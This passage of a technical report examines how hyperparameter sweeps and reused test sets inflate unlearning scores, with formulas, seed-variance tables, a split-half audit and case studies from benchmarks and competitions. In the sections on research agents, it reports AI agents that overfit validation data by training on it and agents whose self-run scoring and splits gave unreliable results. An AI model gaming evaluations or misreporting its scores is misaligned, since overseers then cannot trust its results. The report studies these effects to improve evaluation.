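The guarantee fails under adaptive reuse, where each attempt depends on earlier scores. Errors can then grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is far worse for large $k$. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack on a leaderboard for questions that have two possible answers. The attacker knows nothing about the subject and sees only total scores:

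1. Write $k$ complete answer sheets by tossing a coin for every question.
2. Submit them all and note the scores.
3. Keep the sheets that scored 50 percent or better.
4. Make a final sheet by taking, for each question, the answer that most of the kept sheets give.

On 4,000 questions, a coin-toss sheet typically scores within 0.8 points of 50 percent. The kept sheets match the answer key about 0.6 points more often than chance on average, and the vote pools these small advantages. Under a normal approximation, the final sheet scores about 5 points above chance with 200 submissions and about 11 points above with 1,000. The best single coin-toss sheet would score only 2.2 points above chance with 200 submissions and 2.6 with 1,000.

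Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 12,000 questions, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The final answer sheet scored well on those 4,000 but stayed near 50 percent on the other 8,000. Only the attack's last step is adaptive, since the attacker can write all the random answer sheets before seeing any score.

The square root comes from adding errors together instead of picking the largest. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, isolate this in a case simple enough to solve exactly. An analyst has $n$ data points with $d$ attributes, all pure noise with mean zero and variance one. The average of each attribute misses zero by $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ on average, in a random direction. The analyst looks at the directions and builds a combined score, with weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$ chosen so that every miss counts as positive.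 The combined score then averages

$$d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

although its true value is zero. With 200 attributes this is about four times the error from picking the single best attribute.

An ordinary-looking analysis can also inflate a held-out score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 attributes, where the labels are coin tosses. The analyst keeps attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction on both sets, takes the 500 strongest on the training set and combines them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set is above 63 percent, although no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50 percent. Picking the best of 10,000 independent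 random classifiers would have given only about 52 percent.

Unlearning teams make long series of small changes and keep those that seem to help. Suppose a team separately tests 50 changes, such as a new data filter or a slightly different loss weight. None has any real effect on accuracy, but each flips about 15 of the 1,273 forget questions between right and wrong, which moves the score by about 0.3 points in either direction. If the team adopts only the best change, the expected false gain is 0.7 points. If it adopts every change that lowered the score and the effects add up, the false gain is 6 points, though that figure is pessimistic because real changes often overlap or cancel. Estimating the bias therefore requires a record of how the team used the test results, as well as the number of tests.

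Having four answer options gives some protection. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, extend the attack to $m$ options by weighting each option by the scores of the random sheets that contain it. The gain grows like $\sqrt{k/(m^2 n)}$. They also prove that, when $k$ is small compared with $n/m$, no attack that starts without knowledge of the answers can gain much more than $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants, an attacker facing four options instead of two needs between two and four times as many submissions for the same gain, but the gain still grows like $\sqrt{k}$.

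These results show how much inflation is possible rather than how much is typical. An attacker can set every answer separately, while someone tuning an unlearning method has only a few settings, each affecting hundreds of answers. Some ways of releasing scores also keep adaptive error small, which lets a team use held-out questions more often.

### Questions, training seeds and unlearning seeds

Noise in the score comes from random seeds as well as from the choice of questions. Running the same unlearning configuration with another seed gives a slightly different model. The original model also depended on a training seed, and some original models are easier to remove knowledge from than others. Adding questions does not reduce either kind of seed noise.

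Seed noise changes the meaning of selection bias. Suppose each of 200 configurations gets one run with its own unlearning seed, and seeds move the true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Even if the question errors have a correlation of 0.9, the winner's total luck is

$$m_{200}\sqrt{(1-0.9)\times 1.24^2 + 1.3^2} \approx 3.7 \text{ points}.$$

Only about 0.3 of the 3.7 points come from the questions. The published model would do almost as well as reported on fresh questions, because its lucky seed is built into its weights. Someone who reran the winning configuration with a new seed would lose all 3.7 points on average. A developer who releases that exact model can keep the benefit of the lucky seed, but readers who use a paper's recommended method to train their own models can't.

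Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, measured how much results on image classifiers vary with the training seed and with the unlearning seed. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, with 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times from each trained model. The task was to forget either a whole class of images or a subclass. They cite earlier papers that used three, five or ten unlearning seeds but only one trained model.

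With $I$ training seeds and $J$ unlearning seeds for each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{J}\right).$$

If $I$ is 1, the variance cannot fall below $\sigma_{\text{train}}^2$, however many unlearning seeds are used. The table gives the two standard deviations for accuracy on the forgotten images, in percentage points, computed from the average variances that Lanyon and colleagues report.

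| Method | Task | Training seeds | Unlearning seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSIR | Whole class | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Bad Teacher | Whole class | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| SSD, corrected | Whole class | 21.3 | 0 |
| UNSIR | Subclass | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Bad Teacher | Subclass | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Random Labels | Subclass | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| SSD, corrected | Subclass | 17.2 | 0 |

Testing an unlearning method on only one trained model, as is usual, can understate the uncertainty in its score. For example, UNSIR damages the model with specially trained noise and then repairs it. A paper that ran UNSIR with ten unlearning seeds on one trained model would calculate a standard error of about 1.5 points for whole-class forgetting, but the standard error is 6.4 points when variation between trained models is included. Using ten trained models with one unlearning run each would reduce it to 2.5 points but require nine more training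 runs. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that a 95 percent interval 2 points wide would require an average of 184 training seeds for UNSIR, with three unlearning seeds each.

SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget data, is the most misleading case. Once the trained model is fixed, SSD involves no randomness and gives the same score on every run, so researchers normally run it once. Yet its results varied more across trained models than those of any other method. Part of that variation may be avoidable. Lanyon and colleagues had corrected an error in the published code that made SSD slightly random, but they kept the old settings, which may not suit the corrected version. With the original code, the variance in whole-class forgetting was tiny.

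Scores don't always vary more between training seeds than between unlearning seeds. The reverse was true for subclass forgetting with Random Labels, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forget images, and Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate an untrained one on the forget data. An evaluator therefore needs a small pilot with several seeds of each kind before deciding which kind to run more of.

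There is much less evidence for language models. Lanyon and colleagues also ran the methods in a standard unlearning toolkit on TOFU's smallest forget set, using a 1-billion-parameter model with five training seeds and one unlearning seed for each. Some methods, including gradient ascent, gave results across nearly the whole range of possible scores. Because each method was run only once on each trained model, it's unclear whether the training seeds or the unlearning seeds were responsible. The forget-quality score also exaggerates the instability because it is a p-value, which can vary widely even between equally good models. But the retention score, which isn't a p-value, varied widely too.

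Each new TOFU model took about ten minutes to train, so training time is not a good reason to use only one. WMDP tests knowledge that models learn in pretraining, which few evaluators can repeat with a new seed. WMDP results therefore apply to the particular models tested, and a method tuned on one of them may work partly because of features specific to that model.

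## Measuring the share of a reported gain that is due to selection

The formulas for selection bias depend on how much the configurations' errors have in common and how much the configurations truly differ, both of which a team can only guess before a sweep. After the sweep, the team can measure the selection gap by choosing a winner on half of the questions and scoring that winner on the other half.

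### The split-half experiment

1. Score every configuration on every forget and retain question, and save each answer as right or wrong.
2. Split the questions at random into two halves, A and B.
3. Apply the team's own selection rule to half A alone.
4. Compare the winner's score on A with its score on B.
5. Repeat with many random splits and average the differences.

Let $F_A(c)$ and $F_B(c)$ be the forget scores of configuration $c$ on the two halves, where lower is better, and let $c_A$ be the configuration that wins on A. The split-half gap is

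$$g_{\text{half}} = \text{average over splits of } \left[F_B(c_A) - F_A(c_A)\right].$$

The winner was chosen without using half B, so its score on B is a fair estimate of its score on fresh questions. The sign is reversed for retain questions, because a higher score is better on them.

If the same configuration scored best on every split, this average would be zero, because each question would be in B as often as in A. A gap appears only when the top-scoring configuration varies between splits, which happens when several configurations are about equally good and their ranking depends on chance.

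The measured gap overstates the gap for the full test, because scores on 200 questions are noisier than scores on 400. With normally distributed errors, the full-test gap is $g_{\text{half}}/\sqrt{2}$ if the configurations are all equally good, and $g_{\text{half}}/2$ if their true differences are much larger than the noise. Choosing on nine tenths of the questions would make this correction small, but then the same configuration would win in nearly every split, and the estimate would depend on the few splits where another one wins.

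The share of a reported gain that comes from selection is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{baseline}}}{F(\text{baseline}) - F(\text{new})},$$

where the denominator is the gain as reported and both gaps are full-length ones. A baseline that the team ran once, with settings that nobody tuned on these questions, has a gap of zero. When the reported gain is small the ratio becomes unstable, and it is better to give the gap and the gain separately.

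Step 3 has to reproduce the rule the team actually followed, including any informal vetoes. In *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Sun and Li (2025) published scores for dozens of settings they tried for an unlearning competition. One setting reached a total of 0.550, but they rejected such settings because MMLU accuracy had dropped to 22.9 percent, and the setting they call their best scored 0.421. A replay that picked the highest total would choose a model they had rejected. Their sweep also can't be used for the experiment, because they report only total scores, which can't be split by question.

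The experiment isolates selection because everything else affects both halves alike. On TOFU, for example, the method trains on the forget questions themselves, which inflates the scores on A and B equally and so cancels out of the difference. The effect of a lucky unlearning seed also cancels out, and only a rerun with new seeds can reveal it.

This estimate can still miss some selection. If the team chose each new configuration after seeing scores on all the questions, the search had already adapted to half B as well as half A. The estimate is therefore probably too low for a search by hand, but it should be about right for a grid that the team wrote down in advance. It also leaves out any selection that happened before the sweep, such as the choice of forget data.

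### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A team runs 40 configurations of a new method and tests each on 400 four-option forget questions. Configuration 22 scores lowest, at 29.0 percent. The baseline, which the team ran once with default settings, scores 36.0 percent, so the team reports a gain of 7 points. An auditor obtains the saved answers and makes 1,000 random splits.

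| Split | Winner on A | Score on A | Score on B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Configuration 17 | 27.5% | 32.0% | 4.5 points |
| 2 | Configuration 31 | 28.5% | 30.5% | 2.0 |
| 3 | Configuration 22 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 4.0 |
| Average of 1,000 | | 28.0% | 31.8% | 3.8 |

The full-length gap is between $3.8/2 = 1.9$ and $3.8/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.7$ points, or 27 to 38 percent of the reported gain. The new method still beats the baseline, but by 4 or 5 points instead of 7. The earlier formulas give these averages for 40 configurations whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 and whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. In that case the exact gap is 2.3 points, or about a third of the gain.

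The thousand splits all reuse the same 400 questions, so they can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 400. If luck on those questions had made configuration 22 win nearly every split, the measured gap would have been close to zero even though its score was inflated. The experiment estimates how much a sweep of this kind inflates its winner's score on average, and the estimate can be wrong for a particular winner.

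### Why nothing needs retraining

Splitting the questions changes which answers are used to choose a model, but not the data any model was trained on, so none of the 40 models needs retraining. A team that saved the models' answers can run the whole experiment on a laptop in seconds. The invented sweep produces 16,000 right-or-wrong entries, which fit in two kilobytes, so there is little reason not to save them.

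If only the checkpoints survive, someone has to run the questions on them again, which takes far less compute than unlearning. Outsiders can do this too. Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450 checkpoints, including the models they used to compare eight unlearning methods. Running the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set on all of them would take about 180,000 short answers. An auditor would have to exclude the models that never went through unlearning, such as those for testing metrics. The auditor would also need to find a complete sweep for at least one method, because a collection of only the winning configurations would lack the ones they were chosen over.

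TOFU's forget quality is a poor score for this purpose because it is a p-value. Such p-values tend to rise when the test has fewer questions, so a result on 200 questions isn't comparable with the published one on 400. An average over questions, such as the mean truth ratio, avoids that problem.

A recent benchmark and two competitions come close to the split-half experiment, but none reports it. Each holds something back from tuning, but the resulting difference reflects other factors as well as selection.

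### GEMMU

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents GEMMU, a benchmark for models that answer questions about images as well as text. Its 139 concepts are real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models learned about in pretraining. Each concept belongs entirely to the forget set or the retain set. Each has five images for unlearning and ten different images for testing, and the test questions reword the training questions.

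Chew and colleagues ran nine methods on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Judging by the published grids, they tried four to six configurations per method, and most methods ran for eight epochs. They scored every checkpoint by subtracting its average on the forget training questions from its average on the retain training questions, and used this score to choose both the configuration and the epoch. The test images did not influence either choice.

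In the example Chew and colleagues plot, accuracy on the concepts to be forgotten is lower for the training images than for new images of the same concepts. For the concepts to be retained, it is higher for the training images. Testing on the training images therefore makes both removal and retention look better than they are. The difference is much larger for questions with an image than for text-only questions. That makes sense because a text question names the concept, whereas a photo of Tokyo Tower can show it from any angle and in any weather. The paper shows these gaps as curves and gives no table of training scores, so there is no average gap to quote.

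The training questions had two jobs in GEMMU. The methods trained on them, and the selection rule used them to pick the winner. The gap between training and test scores thus combines example overfitting with selection overfitting. Anyone with the question-level scores could separate the two by splitting the training questions into halves A and B and choosing on A:

$$F_{\text{test}}(c_A) - F_A(c_A) = \underbrace{F_B(c_A) - F_A(c_A)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{F_{\text{test}}(c_A) - F_B(c_A)}_{\text{fitting}}.$$

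The model trained on both halves, so the first term is due only to selection. The second is due to fitting and to any difference in difficulty between the training and test images, which would show up in the original model's scores. Chew and colleagues say they made no separate validation set because five training images per concept were too few to divide, and they recommend one for larger benchmarks.

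Selection probably accounts for little of GEMMU's gap. The searches were short and the configurations gave very different results (two methods even swap places when their shared learning rate changes), so chance probably had little effect on which configuration was chosen. This is a guess based on the design, and it can't be confirmed from the published figures.

The ranking of methods also differs from earlier benchmarks. MANU, which prunes neurons that matter more for the forget data than for the retain data, had beaten gradient difference on MLLMU-Bench. On GEMMU, gradient difference ranks first on LLaVA and second on Qwen, while MANU ranks sixth and fifth. GEMMU uses held-out images, but it also replaced invented facts with pretrained knowledge and tuned each method separately. Any of these changes could alter the ranking, so the difference shouldn't be attributed to the held-out images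 alone.

The test's retain questions are also less independent of the training data than they seem. LLaVA scored 65.8 percent on fill-in-the-blank text questions about retained concepts before unlearning and 87.5 percent after gradient difference. The method trains on the retain data, which cover the same facts in other words, so the model learned some of the answers. Using new images and new wording in the test can't detect this, and the higher score improves the method's ranking.

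### The 2023 competition

The competition that Triantafillou and colleagues organised at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had better protection against tuning on the test. It ran on Kaggle from September to November 2023, with 1,923 submissions from 1,121 teams. Teams submitted code and never saw the face images or the models, but they did see their scores on a public leaderboard.

The score depends on attacks designed to distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones by their outputs. The organisers also kept these attacks and their processing of the outputs secret, so that nobody could build a method around them. At the end, they split the data into new forget and retain sets with a fresh random seed, reran every method, and awarded the prizes on this private split.

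The change in score from the public to the private split would reflect selection almost entirely, because teams could tune only on the public split. The code ran again on the private split's forget data, so any tendency to overfit the examples it was given would have affected both scores. But Triantafillou and colleagues don't report how far teams moved between the two leaderboards. Kaggle still shows the final ranking, and an auditor who also had the public scores could calculate the average drop for the teams that led the public leaderboard.

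That drop would reflect more than each team's own tuning. The 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions, an average of fewer than two each, though the leaders may have made more. The number of teams was probably a larger source of luck than each team's tuning. If all the teams had been equally good and their errors independent, the public leader's score would have been more than three standard errors too high. A private split corrects the public leader's score, but the private leader is again the best of 1,121, so luck inflates its score too.

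The later comparison with older methods is cleaner. Triantafillou and colleagues took seven of the top eight entries on the private leaderboard and tested them with a fresh seed for the data split. They compared these entries with five methods from the literature, which they tuned on the final score itself, with up to 27 configurations per method and ten repeats per configuration. Any selection luck in this comparison would have favoured the older methods. Several entries still beat them, so luck on the leaderboard can't explain that gain. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the entries had another advantage, since their designers had worked for weeks to improve their scores on this particular metric.

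To test how well the methods carried over to another task, the organisers ran them on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits with 62 classes. They cut it down to the size of the face dataset to give the old settings a good chance of working. They ran each method once with the settings from the face data and once after tuning three settings, trying three values for each.

Only some of the leading entries beat the older methods on FEMNIST. Sebastian, which resets 99 percent of the weights in most layers and then retrains on the retain data, did best by far with its settings unchanged. The organisers found no good settings for Fanchuan in the grid. Seif weighted its loss by the age groups in the face data, with ten classes hard-coded, and the organisers had to remove this weighting before the entry would run. Random Label, one of the older methods, overtook some of the entries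 after light tuning.

A poor result on FEMNIST is only weak evidence of selection overfitting. The best learning rate may differ between faces and handwriting, in which case a method could do worse on FEMNIST even if luck played no part in its earlier result. The light tuning also adds a little selection, because it used FEMNIST scores. Triantafillou and colleagues present the test as a check on how easily others can reuse a method, and warn that thorough tuning could change the ranking again.

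An appendix to their paper contains the most direct measurement of selection, though it measures selection by the evaluator. For every forgotten image, the evaluator tries many thresholds for separating the outputs of unlearned models from those of retrained ones, keeps the one that separates them best, and reports how well it does on the same outputs. This makes the attack look stronger than it is and the unlearning look worse.

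Triantafillou and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 1,024 models of each kind for choosing the thresholds and another 1,024 for measuring how well those thresholds worked. The forgetting scores rose, as expected, but the ranking didn't change, and they judge the effect to be mild. They also smoothed the outputs in the second version to avoid error rates of exactly zero, so using separate models may not explain the whole rise. Still, the result shows that selection can lower a method's score as well as raise it, depending on who is choosing.

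### SemEval-2025 Task 4

SemEval, a workshop that sets shared tasks for language researchers, ran a similar competition for language models. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, to memorise invented stories, invented biographies with personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. They released some of this material with a suggested split of 80 percent for training and 20 percent for validation. Teams submitted code, which the organisers ran on private forget and retain data.

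The final score is the average of three numbers: MMLU accuracy, a task score that combines 12 measures of forgetting and retention, and a membership score. The membership score depends on an attack that guesses whether the model trained on a given text. If the attack's success rate (AUC) is $a$, the membership score is $1 - 2|a - 0.5|$, which is highest when the attack performs at chance ($a = 0.5$) and zero when the attack is always right or always wrong.

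Because the data was private, teams could not easily tune on the official forget questions. However, each team could enter up to five versions, and the organisers kept the best, which is selection on the private data. Teams could also tune on MMLU, whose questions are public. The organisers disqualified 7-billion-parameter entries that scored below 37.1 percent on MMLU. Most entries finished above this threshold, which the organisers take as a sign that teams deliberately stopped unlearning just before their scores fell below it.

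Three teams published local scores that one can set beside their official ones.

| Team and model size | Final score, local → official | Task score | Membership score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 7 billion | 0.806 → 0.487 | 0.939 → 0.944 | 0.997 → 0.048 | 0.480 → 0.471 |
| Agrawal and Huang, 7 billion | 0.467 → 0.711 | 0.775 → 0.964 | 0.217 → 0.894 | 0.410 → 0.275 |
| Bronec and Helcl, 1 billion | 0.494 → 0.586 | 0.394 → 0.887 | 0.821 → 0.622 | 0.266 → 0.248 |

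The first row looks like a clear case of selection. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) merged a model that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little. They compared five ways of merging, whose local scores ranged from 0.244 to 0.806, and submitted the best. Its official score was 0.319 lower than its local score.

Nearly all of that drop comes from the membership score, and the other two numbers barely changed. The local winner had an attack success rate of 0.501, almost exactly where the membership score peaks. Small changes in how much a model forgets can lower that score a lot. On the private data, the merged model scored about as badly on this measure as the over-forgetting model had locally. Xu and colleagues suspect that the two data sets differed. A setting that balances forgetting exactly on one data set may not do so on another,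 and testing on more questions from the first would not have revealed the problem.

The amount of data is one likely reason that official and local scores differ. Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, put the private data at about twice the size of the public data. That is hard to reconcile with the organisers' total of 4,394 examples, since Agrawal and Huang count 2,780 in the public release. But if the private data were larger, the same number of epochs would mean more training steps and more forgetting. Their results are consistent with this. Their official task and membership scores were far above the best local ones they published, and MMLU accuracy fell so low that the organisers disqualified the entry. The submitted settings may also have differed from those in their local comparison.

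Bronec and Helcl (2025), in *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, also scored higher in the official run than in their local tests, mostly because their task score more than doubled. They computed their local scores on validation examples that the method hadn't trained on. In the official run, the same private data seem to have been used for both unlearning and testing, which makes a high task score easier to reach. Mistakes can also change scores, and an error in their script cut their larger model's run from 20 epochs to three.

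The changes are too large in both directions for a selection gap to be visible in the table. If the organisers kept the answers to individual questions, they could measure one by splitting the private questions in half, choosing each team's best entry on one half, and comparing that entry's scores on the two halves. The rule that keeps each team's best of five entries probably matters. Bronec and Helcl ran each of their settings with five seeds, and for the settings they submitted, the final score had a standard deviation of about 0.04 on the smaller model and 0.07 on the larger. A team that entered the same method five times with different seeds could expect to gain 0.04 or 0.09 from luck alone.

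Bronec and Helcl's search also contains a small accidental test of selection. On the smaller model, they tried 14 combinations of two retention weights with five seeds each, and the best combination averaged 0.494. They then ran a second search over another setting, which happened to include the same combination, and it averaged 0.485 over five more runs.

The formula for configurations with real differences predicts a drop of this size. The 14 averages have a standard deviation of 0.079, and the noise in each average is about 0.021, which gives an expected bias of 0.009. The observed drop has a standard error of about 0.025, so the exact match is a coincidence. Both searches used the same validation questions, so the drop measures only the effect of lucky seeds, not of lucky questions. By the same formula, running each combination only once would have raised the expected bias to about 0.04.

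## Why reused benchmarks often overfit less than theory allows

Researchers have tuned models on a few well-known benchmarks for years, yet tests on fresh data have shown far less overfitting than worst-case bounds allow. An unlearning team could reasonably cite these results to defend tuning on its own evaluations, but much of this evidence depends on conditions that unlearning evaluations lack, especially very large test sets.

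### Fresh data for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that had been heavily used for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could, then ran published models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

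Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The newer models' lead grew, with each point of improvement on the old test corresponding to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If that lead had come from tuning on the old images, it should have shrunk on the new ones.

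Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They had asked crowd workers whether each candidate photograph showed its category, and favouring photographs that more workers had accepted could raise average ImageNet accuracy by 14 points. An auditor who writes new forget questions to check a suspicious result faces the same problem. If the unlearned model scores higher on the new questions, they may only be easier. Running the original model on both sets of questions would help show whether they are.

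The experiment can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount. Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test because their public and private scores usually come from a random split of the same test data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, the largest had 35,247 submissions.

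In most of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within 2 points and as likely to be negative as positive. The top tenth of submissions also usually showed gaps of less than a point, so the overall average was probably not hiding a larger gap among the leaders. A stricter statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce, particularly near the top, but with hundreds of thousands of test examples, such a test can detect gaps too small to matter.

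Five competitions had much larger differences. One had a split that wasn't truly random. The other four had small test sets, such as a public set of 90 examples or 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. The pattern of little overfitting may extend beyond classification, since *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) found no substantial overfitting to reused validation data in six forecasting contests.

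### Why reuse did so little damage

The size of the test set explains a lot by itself. Researchers usually test ImageNet models on 50,000 images, so a model with 75.6 percent accuracy has a standard error of 0.19 points. Even the best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy. Adaptive reuse could cause more overfitting in principle, and researchers have proposed several reasons why it doesn't.

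Reusing a benchmark often causes less overfitting than theory allows, partly because models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their errors were independent. On 27.8 percent of the images, all 66 models were right, so those images don't affect how the models rank.

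By the formula for correlated errors, this agreement implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce selection bias by a little over a third. Mania and colleagues found similar agreement within a single automatic search over network designs for CIFAR-10. Twenty random candidates from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8 percent and agreed on 97.5 percent of images. Independent errors would have given about 94 percent agreement, so the correlation is again about 0.6. The resulting reduction in selection bias is useful but modest compared with the effect of having 50,000 images.

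Another reason is that each score reveals less about the correct answers when each question has many possible answers. Feldman and colleagues deliberately tried to overfit ImageNet, starting from a good model's predictions. They focused on the images where the model was least confident and considered only its top few guesses for each. Their best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions, and it used a sophisticated method that few people would arrive at by accident.

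In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) offer a more general explanation, that successful training methods have short descriptions. They imagine an expert who knows everything discovered before the test set existed and nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the number of bits this expert would need to reproduce its result. A technique invented after the test set must be described in full, because it may have become popular by doing well on that test.

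At most $2^b$ models can have a description of exactly $b$ bits. The bound for a fixed list of $k$ models, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, therefore applies with $k = 2^b$, even if the team chose its model adaptively. With probability $1-\delta$, no measured accuracy is off by more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Arora and Zhang use a version of the bound that is tighter for models with few errors. They estimate that describing ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet model, to an expert takes between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they encode English and how much they assume the expert knows. The model's measured error is 4.5 percent, counting an answer as right if the true category is among its top five guesses. Their upper bound on the true error is between 7.4 and 9.5 percent. This limits how much the model could have overfit but doesn't show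 that it did.

### Research agents and 32-token summaries

AI agents make the description-length idea testable, because a fresh copy of an agent knows nothing about an earlier run except what someone puts in its prompt. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The experiment had three steps:

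1. An explorer agent repeatedly changed its training code and saw only its score on a validation set after each attempt.
2. Each time the score reached a new best, another agent compressed the winning strategy into at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).
3. A fresh agent received this summary and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code, and trained its own model.

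The fresh agent's model matched the explorer's on 38 of 41 such checkpoints, and the three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Fresh agents given a blank summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the improvement came from the summary's few tokens. The explorers' scores on validation data and separate holdout data also stayed close throughout.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told explorers to maximise the validation score above all else and gave them direct access to the validation examples. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, for example from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the holdout result. Fresh agents, now with 128-token summaries, failed to reproduce the validation result at each of those 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the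 other 64.

The detection is impressive, but the overfitting it caught was blatant. The explorers typically trained on the validation examples, and the fresh agents couldn't copy this because they didn't have those examples. The threshold for a match was also generous, since a result could be up to 5 percent worse in relative terms. If the explorer's model had 94 percent accuracy, a copy with 90 percent would pass. A selection gap of 2 or 3 points could therefore go unnoticed, and a gap that size can decide whether an unlearning result is "near random".

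### Where reuse did cause harm

Hyperparameter searches on small datasets give less reassuring results. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs to see whether continued tuning had made a team's choice of configuration worse. This is different from whether the winning score was too high, because a team still picks the right configuration if every score is inflated equally.

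Let $\lambda_s^*$ be the configuration with the best validation score after $s$ attempts, and $\text{test}(\lambda)$ the error of $\lambda$ on separate test data. Relative overtuning after $t$ attempts is

$$\frac{\text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{s \le t}\text{test}(\lambda_s^*)}{\text{test}(\lambda_1^*) - \min_{s \le t}\text{test}(\lambda_s^*)}.$$

The value is 0 when the latest winner is the best winner so far, and 1 when tuning has lost everything it gained over the first configuration.

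About 60 percent of runs had no overtuning, and about 10 percent had a value above 1, meaning the first configuration would have been a better choice than the one selected by tuning. These figures exclude the 38.5 percent of runs in which tuning never improved the test result more than negligibly. Overtuning also varied greatly between collections. One had almost none, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15 percent lost all their gains.

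One of those two collections used datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. A simple split that reserves a fifth for validation gives 100, 200 or 1,000 examples for choosing a configuration, about as many as there are questions in many unlearning tests. The odds of overtuning were roughly half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. Schneider and colleagues also found that binary tasks were generally more prone to overtuning than those with many classes, as Feldman and colleagues' theory would suggest.

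Research agents also show a gap between validation and test results. MLE-bench tests agents on past Kaggle competitions. Toledo and colleagues found in 2025 that choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would raise the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This increase overstates the harm from validation overfitting, because choosing by test score also favors entries that did well on the test by chance.

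*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) traced much of the problem to unreliable scoring. When agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, their average percentile on the competition leaderboards was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When the researchers fixed the splits, hid the labels and ran the scoring themselves, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Choosing the final entry on data held out from the search made little further difference.

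This evidence is more consistent with the Kaggle record than it first appears. Repeated use of a fixed, hidden validation set did little damage, while changing splits and faulty scoring code did a lot. An unlearning team that lets an agent tune its method should therefore keep the questions and the scoring script out of the agent's control, although this doesn't address the size of the question set.

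### What carries over to unlearning

**Large test sets** are mostly missing. TOFU, MUSE's news test and WMDP's biology test each have between 40 and 1,273 forget questions. RWKU's 13,131 forget questions exceed the suggested minimum of 10,000, but they cover only 200 people. If a configuration happens to unlearn one person well, its scores on all of that person's questions, about 66 on average, may fall together. The effective sample is then smaller than the number of questions, as it was with the seven people's brain recordings. The test set for retention is larger, provided the team runs all 14,000 or so MMLU questions.

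Forget scores are also noisier for the same number of questions. At 27 percent accuracy, the standard error is about two and a half times what it would be at 96.8 percent, the accuracy typical of the CIFAR-10 search. ImageNet scores become more precise as models improve, but forget scores stay noisy as removal improves.

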